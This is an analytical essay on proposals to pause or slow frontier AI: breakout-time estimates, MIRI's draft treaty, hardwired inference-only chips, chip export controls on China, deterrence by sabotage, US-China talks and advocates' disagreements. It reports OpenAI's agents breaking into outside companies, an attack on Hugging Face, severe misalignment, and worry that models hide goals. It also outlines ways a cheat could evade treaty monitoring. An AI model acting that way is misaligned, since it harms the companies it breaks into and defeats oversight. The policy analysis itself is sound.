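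### Breakout time

No inspection system catches every violation immediately, so it matters how much harm a cheat can do before anyone notices. Breakout time is how long a party that breaks an agreement would need to reach the forbidden capability. Inspectors must detect the violation, and governments must respond, within that time.

The idea of breakout time comes from nuclear diplomacy. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year from having a bomb. *AI Breakout Time* (2026), a forum post, proposes at least two to three years for AI, so that governments would still have a year even if the estimate were badly wrong. The limit on capability would then be well below the level that is dangerous in itself, because a model just short of that level could help its owner reach it quickly.

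A rough formula shows what shortens breakout time. If a dangerous model takes $M$ chip-months to train with the methods available when the agreement begins, better methods have since cut that by a factor $A$, and a cheat has $n$ hidden chips, the training run takes

$$B=\frac{M}{A\,n}\ \text{months.}$$

GPT-6 Astra probably took about 500,000 chip-months. Suppose a dangerous model would take ten times as many, and the hidden chips are as good as Astra's.

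| Hidden chips | At the start | Two years later, if methods improve threefold a year | Two years later, if they improve half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 months | 5.6 months | 17 months |
| 300,000 | 17 months | 1.9 months | 5.6 months |
| 1 million | 5 months | 17 days | 1.7 months |

The first column is the least worrying, but even in it, only the smallest stock of hidden chips leaves two to three years. The formula overstates how easy cheating would be by assuming that the cheat could connect all its chips into one cluster, although gathering even 100,000 of them would leave traces. But it also leaves out any help from existing AI models, which would make cheating easier.

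If breakout time has become too short, *AI Breakout Time* suggests lengthening it by deleting the strongest models, so that anyone who cheated would have to start from weaker ones. It leans toward deleting at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's best models, since full recursive self-improvement may be only one or two years away. But no country can prove that it has deleted every copy, so an honest country could end up weaker than one that secretly kept a copy.

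Gan calculates how growing compute affects the same problem. In his example, a follower six months behind a leader that has stopped needs 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader and that contribution shrinks as the gap closes. Chips accumulate during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating at month 24 needs only 5.7 months. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when the leader would have less time to respond, and from month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties.

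Joint safety research that both sides can verify extends this limit to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never works. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. None of these limits comes close to the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

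Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. He also counts only the money spent on monitoring, not the secrets it reveals, so the real limit could come sooner. But he assumes that countries keep doubling their compute every six months while they pause. An agreement that also stopped the production of training chips would remove the main reason the leader's time to respond shrinks.

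### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that eventually includes nearly every country. The two would be the first members of an executive council, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Each of the two could also gather its own evidence.

The first is the pair of limits on training compute, with monitoring above $10^{22}$ operations and a ban above $10^{24}$. The upper limit would be below the frontier from the start. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

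The second controls chips. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips using sales records, electricity use and short-notice inspections. An owner could keep up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. Inspectors would have constant physical access to monitored chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report from inside them.

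The third restricts research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. For example, better methods for training one model across many sites could make the 16-chip limit easier to evade. One owner of 16 H100s would need about five years to complete $10^{24}$ operations, but with such methods a hundred owners working together could do it in 18 days.

Members would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans to pressure countries that refused to join, and would disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. Scher and colleagues expect other states to follow the United States and China. They think an agreement between those two alone, without enforcement elsewhere, would last a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

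The treaty's proponents concede that it would delay benefits, cost industry and investors money, give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets, and open some new routes to authoritarian power. They also accept that governments do not yet want it. Sceptics think such treaties fail anyway. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* cites the four countries that have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

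The hardest technical objection is that the coalition would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering it each time someone reaches a given score on a capability test with less compute than before. But as the limit falls, inspectors would have to find smaller groups of chips, which are the hardest to detect. The research ban is important because, if it worked, the coalition would rarely need to lower the limit, but it is also the part that inspectors are least able to enforce.

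The treaty also depends on both powers already being very afraid. Governments in the first payoff table would not sign it, or would sign and cheat. Governments in the second would have reason to accept even very intrusive inspection, because inspection would give them the trust that a stag hunt requires.

### The hardwired pause

The hardwired pause relies more on the design of chips and less on watching how people use them. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, sets out the case for it. The three, an economist, a statistician and a philosopher at Berkeley, helped write the proposal.

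The inference-only chips that factories would switch to cannot perform some operations that training needs, so even a large number of them could not train a new model efficiently. Manufacturers could also build them to run only models that had passed safety standards. In the strictest version, they would etch one approved model's design and weights into the circuit. Such chips already exist, but few companies want them because the next model makes them obsolete. They would be a better investment during a long pause, when no new model would replace the one they run.

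Governments would phase out training-capable chips as inference-only chips replaced them. The English version of the article, in Mint, adds that international bodies might run "scientific preserves" where researchers could openly use training-capable chips for declared work.

The supply chain would make the ban enforceable. One of ASML's lithography machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German firm. Fithian told Nautilus that cheating at the necessary scale would be like stealing the Louvre's entire Renaissance collection instead of one painting. A cheater would have to run a huge number of chips for months while pretending to use them for something else.

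He adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. He means this as reassurance about Chinese cheating, but it should worry China, because during the changeover American companies would hold most of the chips that could be used to break the agreement. Chinese inspectors would therefore have more to check. The United States would also be giving up more hardware. Both countries would need a thorough count of existing chips before the pause began, and inspectors would have to monitor those chips until none were left, much as they would under MIRI's treaty.

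Reinforcement learning may be a way around the restriction, because much of its computing goes into having the model attempt tasks, which is inference. If inference-only chips could load any weights, a cheat might use them for the attempts and update the model on a few hidden training chips. A chip with one model's weights built into it would prevent this, because it couldn't run the updated model. But if that model turned out to have a dangerous flaw, its owner couldn't correct the weights without replacing the chip.

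Eichengreen and colleagues think the pause could last ten years or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They list controls on training-capable chips, lithography machines and rare earths, but none on research. On the assumptions used for breakout time, training a dangerous model takes 5 million chip-months at the start. If training efficiency kept tripling every year, it would take about 85 chip-months after ten years, or less than six months on 16 chips. If efficiency tripled every two years, 5,000 chips would need about four months, in a building that satellites might miss. If it tripled every four years, a cheat would need 100,000 chips for about three months, and hiding them would still be difficult.

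A ten-year hardwired pause works if progress in methods slows to about a quarter of its present speed. The ban might slow it that much by leaving researchers few training chips for experiments. But existing models would still run on fast, cheap inference chips and could keep proposing better methods, even if few people could test those methods at scale.

Eichengreen and colleagues admit that governments might lose patience, and that companies with approved models could become privileged monopolies unless regulators prevented it. Holliday and his colleagues studied only a pause that both the United States and China want and can verify. He expects political willingness to be the hardest part, though he thinks a temporary American pause might interest China in a joint one.

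### How an agreement ends

A government is more likely to sign an agreement if it knows how it could leave. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the ozone layer and the climate. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover what happens when one member wants to leave early.

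Finke expects governments to raise a limit on training compute in steps, which would also reduce the danger from overhang. He judges the conditions for each step by four standards, listed here in order of importance. A condition should track whether AI has really become safer, even when companies are trying to satisfy it on paper. It should respect governments' sovereignty, or they won't join. Everyone should be able to verify whether it has been met, and it helps if earlier treaties have used something similar.

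| Condition | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody can dispute whether it has been met | The limits may continue after the danger has passed |
| A fixed term, then a vote on renewal | Easy to verify, with good precedents | The date says nothing about safety, and developers can prepare to race when it arrives |
| Withdrawal by one member after notice | Protects sovereignty | Members may disagree about whether a withdrawal is legitimate |
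| Approval by a council of experts | Tracks the actual risk | Governments may disagree with the experts and resent the loss of control |

MIRI's treaty depends mainly on expert agreement that alignment methods work, and the hardwired pause on a fixed term. Finke recommends combining the two, with an agreement that runs for a set period while an organisation founded at the start works out the conditions under which development could safely resume. Members could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

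He suggests four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to compete, members could leave in time to stay ahead of it. But a member could also use the clause against its partners. Four months is less than Gan's critical window of 6.9 months, the shortest response time at which his agreement still holds. A government preparing to leave could also plan its training runs before giving notice.

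Notice would matter less under the hardwired pause, because a country that withdrew would first have to make or find training chips. Under a treaty that only monitors chips, the hardware would be ready when the notice expired. Either the United States or China could therefore reject the organisation's conditions and resume training four months later, so the organisation could not maintain a limit that either country was determined to end.

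## Slowing rivals with chip controls, or restraint on both sides

The United States can also try to slow China without any agreement, by refusing to sell it the chips that train frontier models. Some supporters of export controls see them as a way to make caution affordable at home. Their argument has three steps:

1. Controls leave Chinese developers with less compute, so their models improve more slowly.
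2. The American lead therefore grows, or at least survives an American slowdown.
3. American companies or their government spend that lead on safety.

Amodei says the existing controls on chips and chipmaking machines are a major contributor to the American lead, and he wants democracies to tighten them jointly. Others would prefer that the United States and China both hold back. Some of them think chip controls make mutual restraint harder because Beijing sees the controls as proof that Washington wants to dominate.

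### What happened to Chinese compute in 2026

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department began considering applications case by case in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the conditions, which protect American supply, cap shipments at half the number sold to American customers, and require buyer checks, testing in the United States and a 25% tariff. None requires buyers to do anything on AI safety.

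China then kept most of the chips out itself. In July the American official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first Chinese-approved deliveries in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company's American licence apparently covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. By then Chinese chipmakers dominated the home market. In November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping chips of the H200's generation to China, but did not explain why.

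Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion in sales of this generation to Chinese customers in the quarter to October, or about 80,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000 in recent months.

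So the first step holds for now, though partly because of Beijing's own choice. That choice may weaken the controls later, since every order from a Chinese chipmaker helps pay for better Chinese chips. Controls on chipmaking machines make those improvements slower and harder. If China succeeded anyway, a joint pause would also be harder to verify, because inspectors would have more factories to watch.

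Smuggling also weakens the controls. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody counts smuggled chips.

Chinese companies could also legally rent American chips in other countries. A rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to stop this, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the limit equals about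 760 H200s. Running at 40% of their top speed, those chips would need five months to perform the $4\times10^{24}$ operations that DeepSeek-R1 took.

The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work, so a company could presumably rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres. That would be a poor way to pretrain a model, but it might work for the task attempts in reinforcement learning, which are easier to spread across sites.

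### How much lead the controls buy

On the Institute for Progress's figures, each doubling of an advantage in compute is worth about 3.25 months. If controls divide Chinese companies' compute by a factor $f$, the American lead grows by about

$$\Delta L = 3.25\,(1-d)\,\log_2 f \text{ months},$$

where $d$ is the share of the gain that Chinese companies recover by copying American models, about half on the institute's estimate. The last column of the table shows how long American developers could then follow a 90-day waiting period before they used up the gain, if the rule costs them four months of progress a year, as in the earlier example.

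| Chinese companies' compute | Change in lead without copying | Change in lead with copying | Time under a 90-day waiting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of what it would have been | +6.5 months | +3.3 months | 10 months more |
| Half | +3.3 months | +1.6 months | 5 months more |
| Half as much again | −1.9 months | −1.0 month | 3 months less |
| Double | −3.3 months | −1.6 months | 5 months less |

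The third row roughly shows what would happen if all 600,000 chips exist and Beijing let them in, since Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million frontier chips to China.

These are useful amounts of time, but a single cut in compute would not provide enough for a long slowdown. Controls that slowed the growth of Chinese compute would add to the lead every year. On these figures, blocking copying would also double the value of any chip control, and American companies can block some of it themselves.

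### Whether anyone has spent the lead

The third step has the least evidence. Anthropic's six-week delay is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, and OpenAI paused some of its work twice. But the United States' lead depends on whichever American company is ahead, and Google kept releasing models. Anthropic and OpenAI paused because of incidents and security problems, and they didn't say they were using time gained from chip controls.

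The US government has shown little interest in using its lead over China to slow AI development. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. In Shenzhen in November, he opposed any global regulation that might hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

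Supporters of controls can fairly reply that a lead only makes caution possible, and that a law like Amodei's waiting period would use the lead for that purpose. But until a country decides to use its lead to slow down, the lead also gives it a reason to keep racing, because every month of the lead seems like one it could lose.

### How the controls look from Beijing

Chinese officials have not refused to discuss AI safety. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke in favour of China and the United States working together on AI in May 2026. His tone changed in September, after Amodei published an essay that called for pacing and described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world. Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and Beijing called the appeals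 a Cold War playbook.

His reaction is understandable. Amodei wanted China to coordinate on safety and also wanted to keep it short of chips, which can look to a Chinese official like a request to stay in second place.

Chinese experts have been more practical, seeking cooperation short of a joint pause. Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that cooperation should go on alongside competition. The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes a Chinese expert who calls a sweeping framework between the two countries "unrealistic". She would start with narrower work, such as technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises and a way to report incidents.

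The two-country game described earlier suggests that controls affect the two governments in opposite ways. A joint pause was worth 50 to each. Suppose that if both race without a catastrophe, the winner gets 80 and the loser 20. A country that wins with probability $q$ then expects

$$(1-r)(20+60q)$$

from racing, where $r$ is the risk of catastrophe. With even odds and a 20% risk, each expects 40, as before. If controls raise America's odds to 80%, China expects only about 26 from racing, but America expects about 54. China now has more reason to accept a joint pause, and America no longer wants one. The American preference flips when its odds pass 71%. If both governments put the risk at 60%, racing is worth at most 32 even to a certain winner, and both prefer to pause whatever the odds.

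The score of 50 for China is also doubtful, since a pause today would keep China behind the United States. China might accept such a pause only in return for something, and chips are an obvious candidate.

### Amodei's combination

Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He thinks the controls protect American companies' lead while they slow down. He also hopes that a coalition of democracies sharing chips among themselves would attract other countries to join on its terms.

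Events in November gave this some support. The American rule on remote access came out three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and the two leaders still promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told the paper that China needed to stop the spiral of new controls. If so, the controls give Washington something to bargain with. But Washington allowed H200 sales in return for a tariff, with no safety commitments, so it has not used that leverage to secure restraint.

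Talks can also weaken controls. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump had put off tougher chip limits and told reporters that nobody would want to insult China just before visiting. He also suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years.

The terms of Amodei's coalition are a further obstacle because members would have to reject AI-powered repression. For Beijing, that would mean changing how it governs. A narrow agreement on training limits would require much less of Beijing.

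### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman object to the race itself in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). The title refers to the wartime project that built the atomic bomb, which some Americans wanted to repeat for AI. They start from two assumptions that people who favour a race usually make, that superintelligence would give its owner enough power to dominate every other state (a "decisive strategic advantage") and that governments are rational and understand this.

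Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make racing extremely dangerous, in three ways:

- **War.** A government that is about to lose everything has good reason to attack before its rival finishes.
- **Loss of control.** Both sides cut back on safety to get there first, so the winner may build a system that it can't control.
- **Tyranny at home.** Even a controlled superintelligence would give a few people in the winning country enormous power, with little to restrain them.

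They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

Someone who wants to race can escape the trap by assuming that superintelligence would bring only a large economic and military advantage. A rival would then have less reason to start a war over it, but there would also be less reason to hurry. A harder objection to answer is that the United States might offer restraint and China might refuse it or cheat, and then the United States would need its lead. This is a good argument for keeping some chip controls while talks go on, but a weaker one for using the lead to go faster, since the danger of war and of losing control of AI would grow in the meantime.

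The argument also depends on what governments believe. If Beijing doesn't expect superintelligence soon, it has no motive to attack and might see little point in a treaty.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, think that fear of attack could restrain both sides. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No state would make a bid for dominance through AI, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the buildings.

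Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in this position, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. To make it more stable, they propose that governments spell out what they would do at each stage and build data centres away from cities. The arrangement needs no treaty and little trust, an advantage over most of the alternatives.

Deterrence through sabotage requires each state to recognise a rival's bid for dominance in time. Data centres are visible, but a company that has automated its research might pull far ahead without building new ones. A foreign spy agency would also see much less than the company's own engineers, so sabotage might come too late.

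The threats may also be hard to believe. An open attack on an American data centre would be an act of war against a nuclear power, so Beijing might hesitate until it was too late, or act early on poor information. A covert attack carries less risk, but its effect may be brief if the developer has backup copies of the model. Fear of sabotage would push both countries to hide and fortify their projects, which would make a joint pause harder to verify.

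Chip controls add to the danger here, because a country that can't catch up can avoid defeat only through sabotage.

### The dialogue since September 2026

The American and Chinese governments had tried talking about AI before. In Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks ended when the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

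Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. The first round took place in September as part of trade negotiations, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments formally set up the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, and China called them the AI dialogue. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the two sides are negotiating over superintelligence as researchers define it.

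On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He described the incident channel as still being built. After the Shenzhen summit he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue would be on 27 November.

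The incident channel could help prevent a mistake that Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warns about, in which a government might take an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies in July, the victims were American. If they had been Chinese, Beijing would have needed to learn quickly that nobody had ordered the break-ins. The channel would be less reliable if the two countries were also secretly sabotaging each other's training runs, because a government that had caused a failure would have a strong reason to deny it.

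None of the measures the governments have announced limits chips, training or research. According to Brookings, the two sides still have to settle how the dialogue relates to chip controls. Because the dialogue began inside the trade negotiations, with Bessent leading for the United States, negotiators could in principle trade chips for safety commitments. It also means that any trade dispute could disrupt the safety talks. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures over the November rule, and the trade truce between the two countries expires in January.

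## Disagreement among AI safety advocates over calling for a pause

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has offered to limit chips, training or research, so people who want slower AI development have to decide what to demand and from whom. Many of them agree that AI could kill everyone but disagree about whether to call for a pause. Some want to demand an immediate stop, while others think that demanding one would reduce their influence, or that a pause would make disaster more likely.

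### The forum debate of September 2023

Six months after the open letter of March 2023, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about pausing AI development. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry about AI. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarised the debate in *Pause For Thought*.

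All the participants thought AI was dangerous, and many had signed the letter, but none of them defended its six-month pause. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. A pause would also have mainly held back the companies that cared most about safety, because they were the most likely to comply.

David Manheim, a policy researcher, wanted to pause until governments had set up an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration for AI. Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended a total stop, which Alexander thought might last a few decades, until people could train dangerous models on ordinary computers. Alexander also described a "surgical pause", which would begin just before AI became dangerous and last almost as long as the lead over less careful developers. If China were two years behind, for example, the pause should last just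 under two years.

Nora Belrose opposed any pause, partly because of overhang. She also expected the least safety-conscious researchers to join companies in countries without a pause, and others to train models illegally on foreign hardware. She also argued that safety researchers would need government approval for their experiments, and that deciding when to end the pause would become a political fight with little connection to the state of the research.

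Afterwards Manheim wrote that many opponents of a pause had been arguing against something its supporters didn't want. He concluded that the two sides mostly shared values but differed in their predictions. People who were optimistic about alignment opposed a pause, and most pessimists were open to evidence that a particular system was safe. He hoped better evidence would eventually lead the two sides to agree.

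### Four positions on advocacy

MIRI wants governments to stop development by treaty. So do PauseAI, a protest group, and ControlAI, which lobbies legislators to prohibit superintelligence. In remarks that thezvi reprints, Nate Soares of MIRI calls the employees' statement of July 2026 "softpedaling". He says some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation between 2 and 20% and others above 90%, and that a bridge would "be closed immediately" if engineers disagreed that way about it.

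Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, told Alexander in 2023 that most campaigners want a long pause. She said alignment research might succeed in that time, or governments might pass effective rules. If neither happened, the pause would still be a period "during which we don't die if alignment isn't going to be possible". So she considers a pause worthwhile even if researchers learn nothing from it.

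Amodei and the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" want the means to slow down, and Amodei also wants to start slowing moderately. He wrote in September that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress." Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". But one signatory, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, thinks the world may urgently need a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". Another OpenAI signatory promised to fight any attempt to pause forever.

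A third group wants to keep a careful developer ahead and have it use its lead for safety work late in development. Alexander defends a version of this in *Against SURA*, a post from autumn 2026. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the view that companies, their employees and whole countries should stop even if others carry on. He still prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts that it will happen. He thinks most of the futures in which things go well come from Plan C, his name for everything else. Under Plan C, companies that take alignment seriously would keep their models under control long enough for AI to do much of the alignment research.

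Belrose and Matthew Barnett think that a pause would do harm even if campaigners got it. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose says she would oppose a global pause even if it were feasible, because the world government needed to enforce it would "greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny". Barnett mainly fears a pause that never ends, but he would consider a licensing system for AI developers. Quintin Pope, another opponent, feared that rules would concentrate AI in a few supposedly safe companies, but he would support regulation that helped small companies catch up or limited uses of AI that concentrate power.

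Alexander finds the fear of dictatorship implausible, since treaties usually fail because governments don't sign or keep them. His reply is more convincing for a weak treaty than for MIRI's, which would need unusually intrusive inspection to work.

### Who has moved since

Amodei has changed his position more than any other company head. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from early 2026, he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on. By September he wanted an immediate slowdown, though he still opposes a pause.

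thezvi moved for a similar reason. Before he learned of the attack on Hugging Face, he thought it premature to force companies to slow down, though he wanted governments to prepare. Afterwards he wrote that OpenAI might need to halt to fix severe misalignment, and that other companies should check whether they had to do the same.

The AI Futures Project now recommends more than moderate pacing. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China", a fallback much like Alexander's Plan C.

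Not all safety advocates have moved towards favouring a pause. In the post *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a pause advocate describes becoming more wary of pausing because of a conversation with a contributor at the research group Anima Labs. MIRI and PauseAI want roughly what they wanted in 2023. Alexander has barely changed his estimate of the danger, which he put at about 20% in 2023 and 25% in 2026.

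Alexander believes that effective altruists, and the overlapping community around the forum LessWrong, have reached a consensus in favour of SURA. thezvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that even a weak version with some fallback is a minority view. Both claims are impressions, not survey results. Signatures on the July statement give a rough count inside the companies. On the day it came out, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI lab, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. But these figures measure support for having the option of a slowdown, and the signatories disagree about using it.

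### How the odds of disaster change the advice

Alexander's main objection to SURA is that some actions improve the chance of a global pause while making things worse if no pause comes. A company that stops alone, for example, may lose its influence over how others build AI. Let $a$ be the chance of a global pause, $s_A$ the chance of avoiding catastrophe if it happens, and $s_C$ the chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is

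$$a\,s_A + (1-a)\,s_C.$$

Suppose a campaign for unilateral stopping raises $a$ by $\Delta$ but lowers $s_C$ by $x$. It helps overall if

$$x < \frac{\Delta\,(s_A - s_C)}{1-a-\Delta}.$$

For example, the campaign might raise the chance of a global pause from 10% to 12%, and humanity might have a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe with a pause. Someone who thinks the chance without a pause is 75%, which is close to Alexander's view, should support the campaign only if it lowers that chance by less than about 0.5 percentage points. Someone who thinks it is 10% should accept a reduction of almost 2 points. The two could therefore agree about the campaign's effects and still disagree about whether to support it.

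Advocates disagree about that too. thezvi thinks reasonable forms of SURA probably improve the odds even without a global pause, in which case there is no tradeoff. Alexander estimates that a very good version of Plan C would work more than 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, calls it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

Manheim hoped that evidence would settle such disputes, but it has only partly done so. The break-ins of 2026 persuaded Amodei and thezvi that the danger was closer, but did not settle the older argument about whether a model that behaves well has good goals. In 2023 Belrose took the success of training models to refuse requests as a sign that alignment was going well, while her critics thought the same training might teach models to hide other goals. In 2026 Alexander still argued that models inherit some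 virtue by learning to imitate people, and thezvi called this at best highly misleading.

### Asking for much or for little

The employees' statement is the strongest evidence for making modest requests. It did not use the word "pause" or mention the risk of extinction, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, whereas no head of a leading AI company signed the 2025 call for a ban. thezvi thinks the drafters got about as much as they could without losing signatures. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project became more optimistic about the future, largely because of the statement.

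Modest requests can also lead to very modest measures. Haggstrom (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who he says needs to "stop the car". When Amodei first called for pacing, Haggstrom thought it meant slowing to about 50 km/h. After reading about Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, he revised this to 85 km/h.

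Lifland's forecasts quantify this complaint. They cover two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Median delay to automated AI research | Median delay to AI that does nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

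The forecasts assume that the rule covers every model improvement throughout the period. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. But he doesn't reject small steps, because they give companies practice in slowing down.

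Another worry is credibility. In 2023 critics such as the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru dismissed the open letter as a distraction from present harms, and people who warned of extinction came to be known as "doomers", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The label doesn't seem to have permanently excluded them from public debate, since by September 2026 Kokotajlo had appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast and Soares on Tucker Carlson's show.

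ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* describes how hesitant the more technocratic safety advocates had been about Carlson, Bernie Sanders and mass campaigning in general. They had reason to hesitate, because organisers of a mass movement can't choose who joins it. In April 2026 police arrested a man on suspicion of throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's house. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Transformer still argues that the movement needs a broader base, and the low turnout at the March protest in San Francisco, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, supports that argument.

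### Whether to work inside the companies

People who want careful companies to stay ahead generally want safety-minded staff to work at them. Under SURA, those staff should quit, whatever their role, even if their employer is better than its rivals. Soares and others who think the companies cannot succeed believe little would be lost if those staff quit.

The most prominent test of quitting while raising the alarm was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. He put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above 10%. Alberto credits his post with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream, and ChinaTalk notes that it reached well beyond the usual audience, including musicians such as Sheryl Crow. thezvi concludes that this approach obviously works.

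It is hard to tell how much was due to Coxon, because his post came soon after reports that the attack on Hugging Face had been much worse than people first thought, and the public was already angry about data centres. A similar post in March might have attracted little notice. Coxon had also worked on pretraining, so his departure took more away from capability research than from safety. His case is weaker evidence on whether an alignment researcher should quit.

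Alexander's strongest argument applies to that researcher, whose replacement may care less about safety. thezvi rejects the related argument that building dangerous AI is acceptable because somebody else would do it. He thinks people may sometimes have to do something wrong to prevent something worse, but shouldn't pretend it isn't wrong.

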